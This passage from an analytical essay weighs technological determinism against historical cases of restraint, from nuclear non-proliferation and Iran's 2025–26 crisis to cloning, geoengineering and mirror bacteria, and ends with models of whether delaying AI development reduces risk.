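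The theory can explain how North Korea, a seemingly weak state, got the bomb, because its artillery could reach Seoul, which made attacking it very dangerous. But the theory may be able to explain too many cases, since researchers have to judge how serious a threat was and how reliable an ally seemed, usually knowing the outcome. Monteiro and Debs (2014) published their coding rules and their reasons for each case in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, so others can at least check those judgements.

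An attack can also make a government want the bomb more. After Israel destroyed Osiraq, Iraq started a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. The raid delayed one route to a bomb, but the new programme was harder to detect. In 1991, American pilots left some of its plants unbombed because their government didn't know about them.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above what power stations need and a short technical step from the 90 per cent typical of bombs. It had not built a bomb and denied wanting one. On 13 June Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. The United States soon joined in, and the war lasted twelve days. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By November the second war had killed at least 8,000 people, according to The New Arab's *UN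 unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*.

The bombing badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich more uranium. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports.

In June 2025, inspectors lost track of the uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60 per cent. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) puts the stock at about 972 pounds, or 441 kilograms. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. The IAEA's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten after further processing. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*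 (2026) cites experts who give the same number.

The IAEA doesn't know the exact location of one of Iran's enrichment plants or whether it contains nuclear material, according to an agency report quoted in Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day.

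In June 2026 Iran pledged not to build a nuclear weapon while it negotiated an end to the war, and Grossi said the pledge would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). Five months later there was still no verification at the bombed sites. On 13 November, Associated Press reported that Iran had told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

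Iran may have something to hide, but it would have a reason to keep inspectors out even if it didn't. As in Iraq, inspectors who located the uranium would help other states bomb it. So although the attacks reduced what Iran can build, they also made it harder to know what Iran is building, which gives its rivals more reason for suspicion.

The attacks have probably also made a bomb seem more valuable to Iran. Fuhrmann and Tkach had found preliminary evidence that the ability to make bomb material protects a state from military disputes, but that ability didn't protect Iran. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody has bombed it since. Whether Iran's leaders act on that comparison depends on whether they think they could finish a bomb before another attack.

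### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections. These give each state less reason to fear that a rival has a secret programme, and make its own cheating riskier. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections. But membership was not always good evidence of restraint. Iraq was a member throughout the 1980s, and its secret programme went undetected until after the 1991 war.

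Of thirteen earlier statistical studies of the treaty, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire the bomb, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. All of them had to account for the fact that states choose whether to join. Suppose 80 states have no interest in a bomb and 20 do, and each interested state has a 6 per cent chance of pursuing one in a given year, whether or not it joins the treaty. If all the uninterested states join, along with half of the others, the yearly rate of pursuit is 6 per cent outside the treaty and about 0.7 per cent inside it. Non-members would then be nine times as likely as members to pursue a bomb, even though the treaty had no effect.

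In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this by matching treaty members with similar non-members. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they matched countries on their estimated likelihood of joining in each year, along with other characteristics. Membership cut the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year by more than four-fifths, from 6.65 per cent to 1.14 per cent.

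Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can measure, and governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The treaty therefore probably restrained some members, but a smaller hidden difference could still mean its true effect was well below the estimate.

The treaty can also restrain a state that had no wish for a bomb when it joined. If later leaders want one, they are still bound by their predecessors' promise and can leave only by expelling the inspectors, which would reveal their intentions to everyone.

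### How well do these causes predict?

In 2015 Mark Bell tested 31 factors that earlier statistical studies had identified as significant causes of the spread of nuclear weapons. He checked whether each still mattered when he changed the other factors in the analysis, and whether it helped predict cases he had not used to fit the model. He also used a machine-learning method that can find complicated patterns. Only a minority of the factors explained the past well, and even fewer improved predictions.

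This is a good reason to distrust any single number in this literature, including the 1.14 per cent. Only ten states have built the bomb, and researchers disagree about when some programmes began, so recoding a few cases can change a result. But a factor that predicts badly can still matter. If Debs and Monteiro are right, a severe security threat leads a powerful state to build the bomb, while a weak state that tries to build one invites an attack. Averaged over both kinds of state, the threat might appear to have no effect. An effective deterrent, such as the threat of sanctions, is also hard to measure because it leaves few events to count.

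The case histories are therefore at least as important as the statistics. Of the possible explanations, they best support pressure from a protector, because the protector's officials recorded their threats and its allies stopped pursuing nuclear weapons soon afterwards.

### Restraint that depends on somebody else's bomb

The more hopeful of two ways to read this record is that governments set out to limit a weapon of enormous military value and mostly succeeded without a world government. They used promises, trade, inspections and occasionally bombing. Some of the states that stopped had dangerous enemies and the skill to continue, which a strict determinist would not have expected.

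The other reading is that the control came from states that had kept the weapon for themselves. The United States provided nuclear deterrence for West Germany, Japan and South Korea, as a substitute for bombs of their own. Their choices show that a state can give up the bomb when it has a substitute, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. They don't show what these states would have done if nobody had the bomb and a rival had started to build it.

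The second reading fits the protected allies better, but it goes too far as a general claim, because several of the methods do not require nuclear weapons. Sanctions require a large economy that others want to trade with, and inspections require access. The Allies attacked the plant in Norway before anyone had a bomb, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s although neither had nuclear weapons.

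Brazil and Argentina are the best evidence that rivals can restrain each other without a nuclear-armed protector. Both had secret enrichment programmes in the 1980s, and neither relied on American nuclear weapons for protection from the other. After civilian governments replaced their military rulers, they opened nuclear sites to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect them. Foreign suppliers' restrictions had also made the programmes slower and more expensive. But this was an easy case, because the two countries had not fought each other since 1852 and neither seriously expected a war.

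None of these methods has stopped a great power. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb and later considered attacking China, but the government attacked neither. Sanctions are also weak against a state that has a large economy or already trades little with the states imposing them. For every state to forgo nuclear weapons, the most powerful states would have to be restrained too, and on Debs and Monteiro's theory they have the best opportunity to build them. No nuclear-armed state would exist to protect the others, so restraint would depend on the powerful states being unwilling to build the weapons, or on others detecting a programme early enough to respond.

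### The debate since Russia's invasion of Ukraine

If allies forgo nuclear weapons because the United States protects them, doubts about that protection should make them less willing to do so. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (May 2023) predicted that American allies would examine their security guarantees more closely as fear of territorial aggression grew, especially if the United States weakened its commitments abruptly and without consulting them. By 2026, some officials and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw were openly discussing whether it would be so bad for American allies to have their own bombs.

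The discussion has gone furthest in South Korea, where polls usually find that about 70 per cent of people want their country to have nuclear weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said South Korea might build its own if the North Korean threat grew worse. Three months later the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely about nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2025 the United States approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines and supported steps towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing. These measures may reassure South Korea enough to keep it from building a bomb, but enrichment and reprocessing would also shorten the time it would need to build one.

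Polish politicians have mostly looked for another protector. In March 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should pursue the most modern capabilities, including those related to nuclear weapons, and said he was talking seriously with France about French nuclear protection. France has far fewer warheads than the United States, and Poland would have to believe that a French president would risk the destruction of Paris to defend Warsaw. De Gaulle doubted that the Americans would take the same kind of risk for France.

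In Japan, talk of acquiring nuclear weapons used to be close to taboo. Since 1967 its governments have followed three principles, which rule out possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them into the country. In December 2025 a security official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government replied that its policy had not changed. Japan already has a large stock of separated plutonium, so lack of ability explains less of its restraint than it does for the other three countries.

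Saudi Arabia's position depends on Iran. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, but neither country has said clearly whether the agreement covers those weapons. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites has made an Iranian bomb less likely in the short run. But until inspectors find Iran's enriched uranium, the Saudi government can only guess how close Iran is to a bomb.

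## What happened when societies tried to give up other valuable technologies?

Many of the states that gave up nuclear weapons relied on an ally that had them. Most other technologies lack this complication, and people have tried to stop or limit many of them. Choosing which cases to examine is difficult, because a selective list could easily make control look either hopeless or effective.

### Two collections of refusals

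Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or declined to develop a technology. He calls the list preliminary, and he scored the strength of restraint in each case by his own judgement. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), on Verfassungsblog, describes some of the cases. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee rejected a national computer network. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

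The sawmill investors misunderstood the law, and rivalry between ministries was one reason the Soviet network failed. These cases show that a useful technology can go undeveloped for a long time, but not that a society can decide to forgo one.

A more serious objection is that many of the listed technologies were poor. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to American buyers, who came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, thinks this effect is far too weak to explain the decline, and points out that battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. If he is right, buyers chose petrol cars because they were better than electric ones.

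Teller's bomb has a similar problem. Because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy, a thousand 10-megaton bombs would destroy about ten times the area of one 10-gigaton bomb. Another entry is Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The United States put the needles into orbit in 1963, and they worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better.

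Maas argues that when a state turns down a promising weapon, people later tend to assume it would never have worked. Technologies that nobody built also leave few records, so restraint may have been more common than it looks. But he accepts that officials often did think a technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant. The 160 cases are therefore only possible examples of restraint until somebody checks what the people involved believed before they decided.

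AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has a narrower criterion that excludes most poor technologies. A technology counts only if someone could expect substantial value from it and passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. The project has investigated three cases: nuclear power, solar geoengineering and human challenge trials for vaccines.

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Pfizer's ordinary trial of its covid vaccine needed more than 43,000 participants to observe 170 cases. AI Impacts thinks that challenge trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had approval. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that this restraint led to 100,000 to a million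 deaths and cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion. These figures are very rough, and elsewhere AI Impacts mentions only "many thousands" of lives.

AI Impacts' explanation is that ethics boards get blamed for approving trials that go badly but get little credit for approving ones that go well. This seems right for Western countries. China and Russia saved time in another way, by starting to vaccinate people in the summer of 2020, before the large trials had finished.

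Across the three cases, AI Impacts found that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. Scientists have unusual influence while a technology is new. Limiting the use of a technology also slows its improvement, as happened with nuclear power. The project's main doubt about these findings is whether anyone could have captured the technologies' value. For example, a month's lead might have saved many lives without earning Pfizer much more money. This doubt is especially important for decisive advantages, because a technology gives its owner power over a rival only if the owner can keep the benefit.

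### Choosing cases before the outcome is known

Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds. Maas looked for restraint, and AI Impacts looks for "promising" examples of it. Barnett and colleagues had the opposite interest when they chose printing, machinery and encryption. A fairer sample would come from a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes.

Delegates to the Hague peace conference of 1899 discussed restrictions on a range of new weapons. They refused to ban submarines or freeze the design of guns and explosives, but they adopted three bans on use. The ban on dropping explosives from balloons ran for five years, and Germany and France did not join its renewal in 1907. The ban on shells designed to spread poisonous gas failed in the First World War. Only the ban on expanding bullets has largely held in wars between states, and ordinary bullets were a good substitute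 for them.

Overlooking failed bans can make later ones look more promising. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg counts this among the more successful bans and quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which called it the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. The Red Cross overlooked the failed 1899 ban on gas shells, which states also adopted before anyone had fired one in war.

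The ban on blinding lasers was still an achievement. A Chinese company was already marketing one in 1995, and the US Army cancelled a similar weapon that year. But an army that can shoot an enemy soldier gains little from being able to blind him, and the treaty allows lasers that only dazzle. Sandberg notes that military interest in blinding weapons seems low.

The table compares ten cases, including failures chosen by Barnett and colleagues and successes from the two collections. Its entries on each technology's advantage, how soon the benefits would arrive, and its substitutes are based on what informed people could have expected at the time.

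| Case | Advantage | Time to payoff | Substitute | Who could develop or use it | Detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, 1500s | Large | Weeks | Poor | Printers in hundreds of towns | Hard across borders | Controls failed |
| British textile machinery, 1718–1843 | Large | A few years | Poor | Several states, with skilled emigrants | Hard | Controls failed |
| Strong encryption, 1990s | Large | Immediate | Poor | Anyone with a computer | Very hard | Controls failed |
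| Firearms in Japan, 1600s to 1853 | Large in war | Immediate | Poor | The shogun and regional lords | Fairly easy | Limited, never given up |
| Blinding lasers, since 1995 | Small | Immediate | Good | Several states | Hard before use | Ban has held so far |
| Covid challenge trials, 2020 | Large but shared | Months | Partial | Countries developing vaccines | Fairly easy | Not used until vaccines had approval |
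| Human cloning, since 1997 | Disputed | Decades for states, under a year for parents | Good for most parents | Dozens of laboratories | Hard | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing, since 2018 | Small so far | Decades for states | Good for most parents | Many laboratories | Hard | Three known children |
| Solar geoengineering, since 2006 | Large but shared | About a year | Poor in the short run | Large and medium-sized states | Easy at full scale | Not deployed at scale |
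| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Small | Not yet feasible | Good | Nobody yet | Hard | Not yet feasible |

Sandberg's survey also covers margarine, recreational drugs, file sharing and online gambling. He concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can make the technology cheaply in small facilities, when the incentives are strong and when many parties are involved. None of the bans he examined was fully effective. The rule is plausible and fits the table fairly well, but he derived it from cases whose outcomes he knew, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

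### Controls on things people already had

In January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters attacking the Catholic Mass, Francis I of France banned all printing on pain of hanging. His own judges objected, and he suspended the ban within about six weeks. Even if he had kept it, he could not have stopped printers in Basel or Antwerp from supplying French readers. Sandberg warns that there is little evidence for the comprehensive ban on printing that the Ottoman Empire is supposed to have maintained until 1727. The story may come largely from Europeans looking for an explanation of Ottoman backwardness.

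Britain restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1718 and the export of textile machinery from 1750. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill and memorized the design of its machines, sailed to the United States. By the end of 1790 he was running a water-powered spinning mill in Rhode Island. Parliament dropped the restrictions on workers in 1824 and those on machinery in 1843. The laws may have slowed Britain's competitors, but the technology depended mostly on workers' knowledge, which customs officers could not search for.

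Strong encryption was harder still to contain, because it could be copied for free. Mathematicians at a British intelligence agency discovered the basic method of public-key encryption in the early 1970s and kept it secret. Two Americans published the idea in 1976, so the secrecy kept the method from others for only a few years. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and copies soon spread abroad. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and the government investigated Zimmermann for three years without bringing charges. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books, and anyone abroad could scan it to make a working copy.

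In 1993 the government also proposed a substitute, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the government a way to decrypt them. Few people wanted the chip, and the following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how users could keep the encryption and disable the government's access.

Companies could export weaker products, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one by trying them. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as long. The weak version was therefore inadequate for a bank, and foreign companies sold the strong one. A 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of the export restrictions in 2000.

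In each of these cases, the others who could use the technology did not want it controlled. Dutch printers, American mill owners and foreign software companies all gained from the restrictions on their competitors.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Firearms in Japan are the most famous supposed counterexample. Portuguese traders brought guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon learned to copy them. In 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga used massed gunners to help win the battle of Nagashino. By the end of the century, Japanese armies had enormous numbers of guns, but the country then seemed to give them up and return to swords.

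In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described how Japan made fewer and fewer guns after the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gunsmiths under central control and restricted their orders. Perrin thought the samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and that Japan could indulge them because it was hard to invade. Maas lists the case as a 250-year ban on firearms.

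Historians of Japan, including Conrad Totman and David Howell, have disputed this account. Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes how widely villagers used guns to drive wild boar and deer from their crops. The authorities licensed and counted these guns, and tried to keep people from shooting each other with them. The regional lords also kept guns for their armies. There was no general ban, and the Japanese never forgot how to make guns.

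War declined in Japan after the shogunate crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638. The country had no major war for more than two centuries, and its guns changed little while European ones improved. Japan's exposure, in the terms of the earlier game, was close to zero because no rival was arming against it. That changed when American warships arrived in 1853, and within fifteen years Japanese armies were fighting each other with imported rifles.

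The case is therefore one of restrained use and a long pause in development. It shows that a government can limit a powerful weapon for centuries if it controls everyone who might use it and has no dangerous enemy abroad. It also fits Dafoe's theory of competition unusually well, because the restraint ended when competition returned.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Some people expected human clones soon, and a few were enthusiastic. Karpf recounts in *The myth of technological inevitability* that Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in *Wired* that June that fear of clones was a form of racism. In 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body, found cloning deeply troubling and called it "a turning point in human history".

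There also seemed to be customers. Playboy's *Cloning* (2001) reported that a company founded by a UFO cult claimed 200 people had agreed to pay as much as $200,000 each. The head of two fertility centres in Kentucky said 700 couples were interested. At least 29 countries and four American states had already banned human cloning, but Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, predicted that demand from parents would override any government's attempt to control cloning.

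About 25 years later, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Sandberg thinks the bans succeeded simply because very few people wanted the technology. The earlier figures came from people with something to sell, and even if all 200 customers had paid in full, the total would have been only $40 million. Most infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm instead. Medical researchers once had another reason for interest, since cloned embryos could supply stem cells that matched a patient. That reason largely disappeared after 2006, when scientists learned to make similar cells from adult tissue, as the law professor Hank Greely explains in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*

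Cloning was also less feasible than the date of Dolly's birth suggests. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported two healthy cloned monkeys after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry* describes a 2020 study that also produced healthy monkeys. At the 2018 rate, a clinic cloning humans would have to transfer about 40 embryos for each live birth, and many women would have failed pregnancies. Few doctors would attempt this even where it is legal.

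Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take generations to produce benefits, which is reasonable for states. A government that cloned its thousand best scientists today would wait perhaps 25 years for the first clones to start work, and the clones might not turn out like the originals. Meanwhile a rival could watch and copy the programme if it seemed to be working. The economist Gilles Saint-Paul also expected slow effects. In his model, which GMWatch's *Cloning looms as economic reality* summarises, people clone the most talented to take a share of the clones' earnings, and incomes become more equal after several generations.

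The reply doesn't work for parents, who would have their child within a year. Silver expected their demand to defeat the bans, but so far it hasn't. Because his forecast was about consumers rather than rival states, its failure is evidence against the broad claim that humanity develops the same technologies whatever anyone chooses, but hardly any evidence against the narrower claim about decisive advantages.

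The bans on reproductive cloning have been easy to maintain because opposition is so widespread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is a crime in countries including France and Singapore. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, written by opponents of cloning, says that it is not part of any respectable research agenda and that polls show overwhelming opposition. If the technique became safe, respectable researchers could take it up and public opposition could weaken.

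A scientist has already defied a similar consensus against heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A review published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions.

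One scientist with a small team broke a worldwide norm, and nobody outside his circle stopped him in time. But no wave of imitators is known to have followed. Most parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can instead have a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene and a child needs two to become ill, on average three-quarters of their embryos will be unaffected. Editing offers much more to people who want to enhance their children, although scientists do not yet know how to do that reliably. The temptation remains, and in 2025 an American company, Preventive, said it had raised $30 million for research on editing embryos.

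### Solar geoengineering

Spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere would reflect a little sunlight and cool the planet. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this, lowering the world's average temperature by about half a degree for a year or so. AI Impacts estimates that deliberate cooling could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Cutting emissions can't replace it in the short run, because the cuts would take decades to have any cooling effect.

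Even with the lowest benefit and the highest cost, a country that received only 5 per cent of the benefit would gain $50 billion for an outlay of $10 billion, and it would not need anybody's help. Cooling is so cheap that the country that wants the most of it can impose it on everyone else, which the economist Martin Weitzman called the "free driver" problem. A determinist should therefore expect somebody to start cooling.

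No country has yet tried to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Scientists hardly studied the idea, which was close to taboo, until the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an essay in 2006 calling for research. The number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts, but outdoor experiments remained rare. In 2021 a Harvard team wanted to fly a balloon over Sweden to test its equipment, without releasing any particles. The team cancelled the flight after environmental groups and representatives of the indigenous Saami people objected, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

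AI Impacts points out that opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, while blocking even the small experiments needed to show this. A few people can hold back a technology worth trillions at the research stage, because scientists need grants, permits and the good opinion of their colleagues. A product that people already use is harder to stop.

However, geoengineering gives its owner very little power over others. A country that cools the planet cools its rivals too, so a state that abstains while its rival goes ahead may even gain, and *l* in the game could be negative. *l* would be positive for a country that expected to lose its rainfall, but even that country would have no reason to race, because it could not protect itself by spraying more particles.

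Countries also lose little by waiting for now. Geoengineering would work within months or years, and the worst damage from warming is still to come, so AI Impacts doesn't find it surprising that nobody has deployed it. The lack of research is harder to explain, but research is already increasing. Britain's research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for the field in 2025, including small outdoor experiments, and a private company, Stardust, raised $60 million the same year. Geoengineering is a good example of deliberate delay, but it will become an example of forgoing a technology only if countries still refuse it when they are much hotter.

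### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria are a rare case of a technology that people are trying to forgo before it exists. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might spread with nothing in nature to control it. They recommended that nobody create one, although some of them had previously hoped to do so.

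The scientists expected it to take at least a decade to build a mirror bacterium, and nobody has built one as of October 2026. The known benefits are modest. Mirror molecules could make drugs that last longer in the body, but chemists can make the molecules without a living mirror cell. As a weapon, a mirror bacterium would threaten its maker as much as anyone else, so almost every state would be worse off for having one, even if no other state did.

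This is close to the ideal case for restraint, but restraint still isn't certain to hold. One laboratory that doubted the danger would be enough to end it, as He's experiment showed. Each advance in building ordinary cells from scratch will also make mirror cells easier to attempt.

### Can any case refute the thesis?

Drago argues that Barnett and colleagues' position is unfalsifiable, because they can call a technology decisive if somebody develops it and not decisive if nobody does. He thinks they do the same with the Apollo programme, which they dismiss as useless even though both superpowers thought they were competing for something vital.

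The charge is fair if defenders judge the advantage after the event. To avoid this, a researcher could choose a date for each technology from before the outcome was known, such as the day somebody first proposed a ban. The researcher would collect what informed people had written by then about how large the advantage would be, how soon it would come and whether anything else could provide it. People who did not know the outcome would score these documents. A technology would count as decisive only if they expected a large gain over rivals within a few years and saw no good substitute. If the thesis is right, somebody will develop and keep every feasible technology that passes this test.

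Evidence of a technology's value has to come from before it was rejected, because rejecting it can change people's opinions of it. Officials who have just cancelled a weapon have good reason to call it useless. If a taboo stops research, a technology may look unpromising only because nobody has improved it. Enthusiasts' claims need the same caution, as the supposed demand for cloning shows.

When we apply these criteria roughly, the ten cases split very cleanly. Printing, textile machinery, encryption and Japanese firearms each offered a large advantage, a quick payoff and no good substitute, although firearms did so only if we count the threat of civil war. Nobody gave up any of the four. The other six each failed to meet at least one criterion, and people have so far held back from all of them, apart from the three gene-edited children born from He Jiankui's work. Geoengineering and the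 challenge trials offered no gain over rivals. Cloning's payoff was too slow, at least for states, and the advantage from blinding lasers was too small.

The split is probably too clean, because anyone who scores these cases today knows how they ended. It also supports the thesis less than it seems to, because the table has no example of a joint attempt to leave a decisive technology undeveloped, which is what the thesis is about. All four technologies that pass were already in use when the attempts at control began, and none of the other six seemed likely to give a quick and overwhelming advantage over rivals.

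The narrower claim could therefore still be true, but it is largely untested outside nuclear weapons. The broader claim, that people's choices make no real difference to which technologies humanity develops, is harder to defend, because governments, ethics boards and small groups of scientists have held back technologies that were cheap, quick or worth trillions. A determinist can still call each case a delay, but should then say in advance how long a delay would have to last to count against the claim. For geoengineering, 2060 would be a reasonable date. If the world is much hotter by then, and dozens of countries could cool it cheaply but none has done so, lack of time would no longer be a convincing explanation.

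## If a technology will come anyway, does it matter who builds it and when?

If the determinists are right, somebody will build every technology that gives a decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues infer that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technology or wait for others to start it. They recommend hastening full automation because they expect it to bring medical cures for billions of people, among other benefits.

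The argument that a technology will come anyway, so it doesn't matter who builds it, works fairly well for a single company. If Mechanize closed tomorrow, other firms would carry on. The argument doesn't work for humanity as a whole, because nobody would be left to build the technology if everyone held back. Even if governments cannot prevent a technology, they may influence when it arrives, what arrives before it and who owns it.

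The inevitability argument removes credit as well as blame. If others would build the technology at about the same time, Mechanize can claim hardly any credit for the cures, because patients would have got them anyway. If Mechanize's work brings the cures forward enough to save many lives, it also brings forward whatever harm the technology does.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a ban has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year. It will almost certainly fail eventually, since its chance of lasting 200 years is under 2 per cent. But it has a 36 per cent chance (0.98 to the fiftieth power) of lasting 50 years, and half of all such bans would last more than 34 years.

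That time is valuable if people use it to make the technology safer. Suppose the technology would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone if it arrived today, and that each year research removes 3 per cent of the remaining risk. The risk at arrival, averaged over all the dates on which the ban might fail, is then about 8 per cent.

During a delay, people would go without the technology's benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If the technology could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. But the first year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points, which in a population of 8 billion saves 48 million lives on average. On these figures, each further year of delay saves more lives than it loses for about 68 years, after which another year of research reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths. If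 the technology could prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to 60 million more deaths, which is more than even the first year would save.

These calculations include only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay, because a catastrophe would prevent those generations from living. Barnett and colleagues say that the benefits of full automation will probably far exceed the downsides, but they don't estimate the size of either.

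The 3 per cent is the least certain number here, and if the true value is much lower, slowing down can increase the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models several rules for pacing AI development, including a ceiling on risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the model's fitted value, the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because developers have to slow down so much that they spend many more months exposed to a smaller monthly risk. For example, a monthly risk of 2 per cent adds up to 22 per cent over one year, while 1 per cent a month adds up to 30 per cent over three years. The exact result depends on how the model measures risk, but the problem applies to any technology that is already dangerous during development.

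A delay reduces risk more if it starts early. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms developing a technology while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. The risk depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, so a firm that pauses above it is still dangerous until the threshold catches up. If the threshold rises at a quarter of the speed of unrestrained development, each year of racing above it takes three years of pausing to make up. Firms that never exceed the threshold run no risk, but they develop at only a quarter of the speed they could.

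Other dangers continue during a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes step risks, which people face once when a technology arrives, from state risks, which build up while a situation lasts. It concludes that delaying superintelligent AI by another year might reduce the total risk, but that a delay of hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise because other dangerous technologies would arrive in the meantime.

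People may also need some experience with a technology to make it safer. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues that expanding a technology slowly gives people time to learn whether it is harmful and to find remedies, which may be harder once the technology is widely used. A complete ban would prevent some of this learning, so a slow start could be safer than a long ban followed by rapid expansion.

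### Which technologies should come first?

Drago's proposal to speed up safer technologies relative to dangerous ones goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Sandbrink et al. (2024) develop it into a general policy in *Risk-sensitive innovation*. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk while advancing defences, safety technologies and substitutes that reduce it. Governments could do this through research funding and regulation, and private donors through the projects they support.

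This is compatible with a weak form of determinism, because prerequisites fix only part of the order in which technologies arrive. Drago points out that nobody has to invent better cyberweapons before better cyberdefences. With nuclear weapons, protection came late. The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, when it already had thousands there. Engineers could have built such locks years earlier, but nobody had made it a priority.

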